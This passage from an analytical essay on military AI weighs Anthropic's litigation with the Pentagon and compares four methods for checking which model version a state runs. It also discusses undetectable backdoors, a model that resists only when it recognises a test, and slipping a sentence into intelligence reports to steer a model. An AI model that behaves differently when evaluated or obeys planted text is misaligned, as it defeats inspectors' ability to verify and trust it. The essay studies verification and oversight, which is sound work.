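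The two courts' accounts of Anthropic's control are easier to reconcile than their rulings. Lin was describing the version already installed, which Anthropic can't reach. The appeals court was also considering the next version, whose disposition Anthropic would shape before the Pentagon received it. The Pentagon could avoid that influence by refusing updates, but Hegseth's thirty-day target rules this out as a general policy. If a military insists on the newest model, each release gives its suppliers another chance to alter that military's resolve.

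The Pentagon responded by changing supplier. Hegseth had told Anthropic's representatives that other companies "would never hold any veto power over" his department, according to the Northern District of California. In April, after the appeals court refused to suspend the designation, Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche insisted that operational control belongs to the president and the department, as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* (2026). Such a strong public claim that the owner decides might lead rivals to attach the reputation to the United States rather than to any developer. But it also showed them that the Pentagon was replacing a model it had used for a year, so whatever they had learned about that model would soon be out of date.

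Both cases are still open. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the first, and the case was continuing in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the California case, the government had already appealed against an earlier order, as Anthropic (2026) noted in its brief, and Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) expected it to appeal against the August ruling too.

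The court records also show why testing a public model is a poor way to learn about a military one. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because it was using the general commercial version instead of one adapted for government. A foreign intelligence service that bought access to the commercial version would see similar refusals and could wrongly conclude that the Pentagon's version would refuse too.

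### Four ways to check which version is running

A rival or inspector that has tested one version of a model needs evidence that the same version will make the decisions in the next crisis. There are four main ways to show this.

To show that it hasn't altered a frozen model, an owner could publish the model's hash, a short string computed from its file. A model with a trillion weights of two bytes each fills two terabytes, so a computer that processes a gigabyte a second could compute the hash in about 33 minutes. With a sound hash function, the chance that two different models share a hash is negligible. Publishing the hash doesn't reveal the weights, but an inspector still has to see the file to confirm the match, and a match doesn't establish that this file is the one in use. A minor repair changes the hash as completely as a new model would, so the hash can show that the model changed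 but not by how much.

In **hardware attestation**, a chip produces a signed report of the software it is running. The chip hashes the software as it loads and signs the hash with a secret key built in by the manufacturer. If the software checks the model's weights as it loads them, the report covers the weights too. The inspector sends a fresh random number for the chip to include, so the owner can't reuse an old report. In a 2024 benchmark, Jianwei Zhu and colleagues found that the protected mode of Nvidia's Hopper chips slowed most typical language-model requests by less than 7%.

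Hardware attestation is vulnerable because the party under inspection owns the machine. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that reads a server's memory traffic using equipment that costs less than $1,000, which any state could afford. They extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD processors and used them to undermine Nvidia's attestation as well. The inspector also has to trust the manufacturer, and China is unlikely to base its security on a signature from an American company's chip.

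**Cryptographic proof.** The owner publishes a commitment to the weights, similar to a hash. For each answer, it computes a proof that these weights produced this output from this input. The inspector can check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting the hardware, and the chance of accepting a false proof is negligible. But computing the proof takes far more work than computing the answer. *zkLLM*, a 2024 paper by Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang, reports needing up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights. If the time grew in proportion to size, a model with a trillion weights would take about 19 hours. Better methods and more chips can shorten that, and an owner could give its answer first and prove it later.

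The proof must also cover the randomness used to generate the answer. Otherwise the owner could run the model repeatedly, keep only the answer they preferred, and truthfully prove that the model had produced it.

**Statistical comparison.** An inspector who can only send prompts can compare the answers with those of a reference copy. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin measured how much two sets of answers differed as strings of characters. With a false-alarm rate of 5% and about ten answers per prompt, their test typically detected an altered model 77.4% of the time. They also tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that didn't match those from the weights Meta had released.

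Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 50% chance that the owner has changed the model. After the model passes this test once, the chance that it is unchanged rises to about 81%, and after two independent passes, to about 95%. But an inspector who ran the test every day would get about 18 false alarms a year.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), by Will Cai and colleagues, showed that tests based only on text struggle when a provider substitutes a very similar model or switches models for only some requests. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), by Timothée Chauvin and colleagues, describes a more sensitive test that uses the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words, which some services reveal. The test detected one step of further training from a single word of output per request, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods.

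| Method | Cost | Chance of error | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published hash | About half an hour of computing | Negligible | The file may not be the one in use |
| Hardware attestation | Under 7% slower in most cases | Depends on the chip's key staying secret | The owner can tamper with the machine |
| Cryptographic proof | Minutes to many hours per answer | Negligible | Covers only the answers the owner proves |
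| Statistical comparison | About ten answers per prompt | Misses about 23% of altered models, with 5% false alarms | Rare or deliberately hidden differences |

The last method suits customers of commercial agents, who can send as many prompts as they like. A foreign government can't send prompts to a model on an isolated military network, so it would need the owner's cooperation to use any of the four methods.

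### Hidden instructions and behavior under test

An inspector who confirms a model's weights can still be wrong about its behavior, which also depends on its instructions. Jensen and colleagues found that the same models' nuclear advice depended heavily on which country they were advising. An owner could publish a hash of the instructions as well. Instructions are short enough for a rival to guess and check against the hash, so the owner should add a long random number to the text before hashing it and keep the number secret until the inspection.

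A hash made in advance can't cover what the model will read during the crisis, such as intelligence reports that haven't been written yet. An official who wanted the model to back down could slip a sentence into one of those reports. None of the four methods can show whether officials will follow the model's advice.

Differences between two versions can also be too rare to find by testing. If an update changes the model's answer to one crisis in a thousand, 300 random trials have a 74% chance of missing the change. An owner can also hide a difference deliberately. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, if secure digital signatures exist, someone can alter a model so that no feasible amount of questioning would find even one input on which the old and new versions differ. Whoever planted the change could still trigger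 it. An inspector therefore needs a hash or a proof to rule out deliberate substitution, because statistical tests can catch only carelessness and crude fraud.

Even an unaltered model may act differently when it suspects it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Newer models are probably better at this.

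A long series of trials gives some protection, because a model would have to recognise almost all of them as tests for the results to be misleading. Suppose a model always resists when it recognises a test and resists half the time when it doesn't. If it recognises 90% of staged crises, it yields in 5% of them and has almost no chance of getting through 300 without yielding. At 99% recognition, that chance is about 22%, and at 99.9% it is about 86%. An inspector can lower the recognition rate by mixing staged crises with routine work on the owner's real systems, but few militaries would allow a foreign inspector to do that.

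### Why a state may refuse

Some of the reasons for refusing would apply to any military inspection. Attestation reports can reveal what machines a state uses and how many, and inspectors need access to networks that the state has good reason to isolate. The developer may also object, because its weights are very valuable and a state that only licenses them may have no right to show them to anyone.

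Publishing hashes has a less obvious drawback. If a researcher discovers a flaw in a model and the owner's published hash stays the same, every rival knows that the owner hasn't fixed it. If the owner published no hashes, rivals wouldn't know whether the flaw had been fixed.

Frequent updates also make it harder to keep inspections up to date. If inspecting each version takes two weeks and a new one arrives every five months, the version in use is unverified about 9% of the time. With monthly updates, including security patches, that rises to nearly half. The owner could delay each update until the inspectors finished, but it would be running software with known flaws in the meantime, and the Pentagon would use up almost half of its thirty days.

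A government may also want to keep its freedom to back down. If inspectors confirmed that a resolute model was in charge, the government would find it harder to replace the model quietly in a crisis it didn't want to fight over. A bluffing government has the most to lose from an inspection, but even one that means its threats may value the uncertainty in crises where it would rather give way.

Delayed disclosure would avoid some of these problems. Whenever a state updated its model, it could publish a hash of the weights, the instructions and a secret random number, then let inspectors check all three against the hash years later, when the model was obsolete. To conceal when real updates happened, it could publish a new hash every week, with a new random number each time. This wouldn't help a rival in the current crisis, but it would eventually establish which version had made the decisions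 in each past crisis and whether successive versions had behaved alike.
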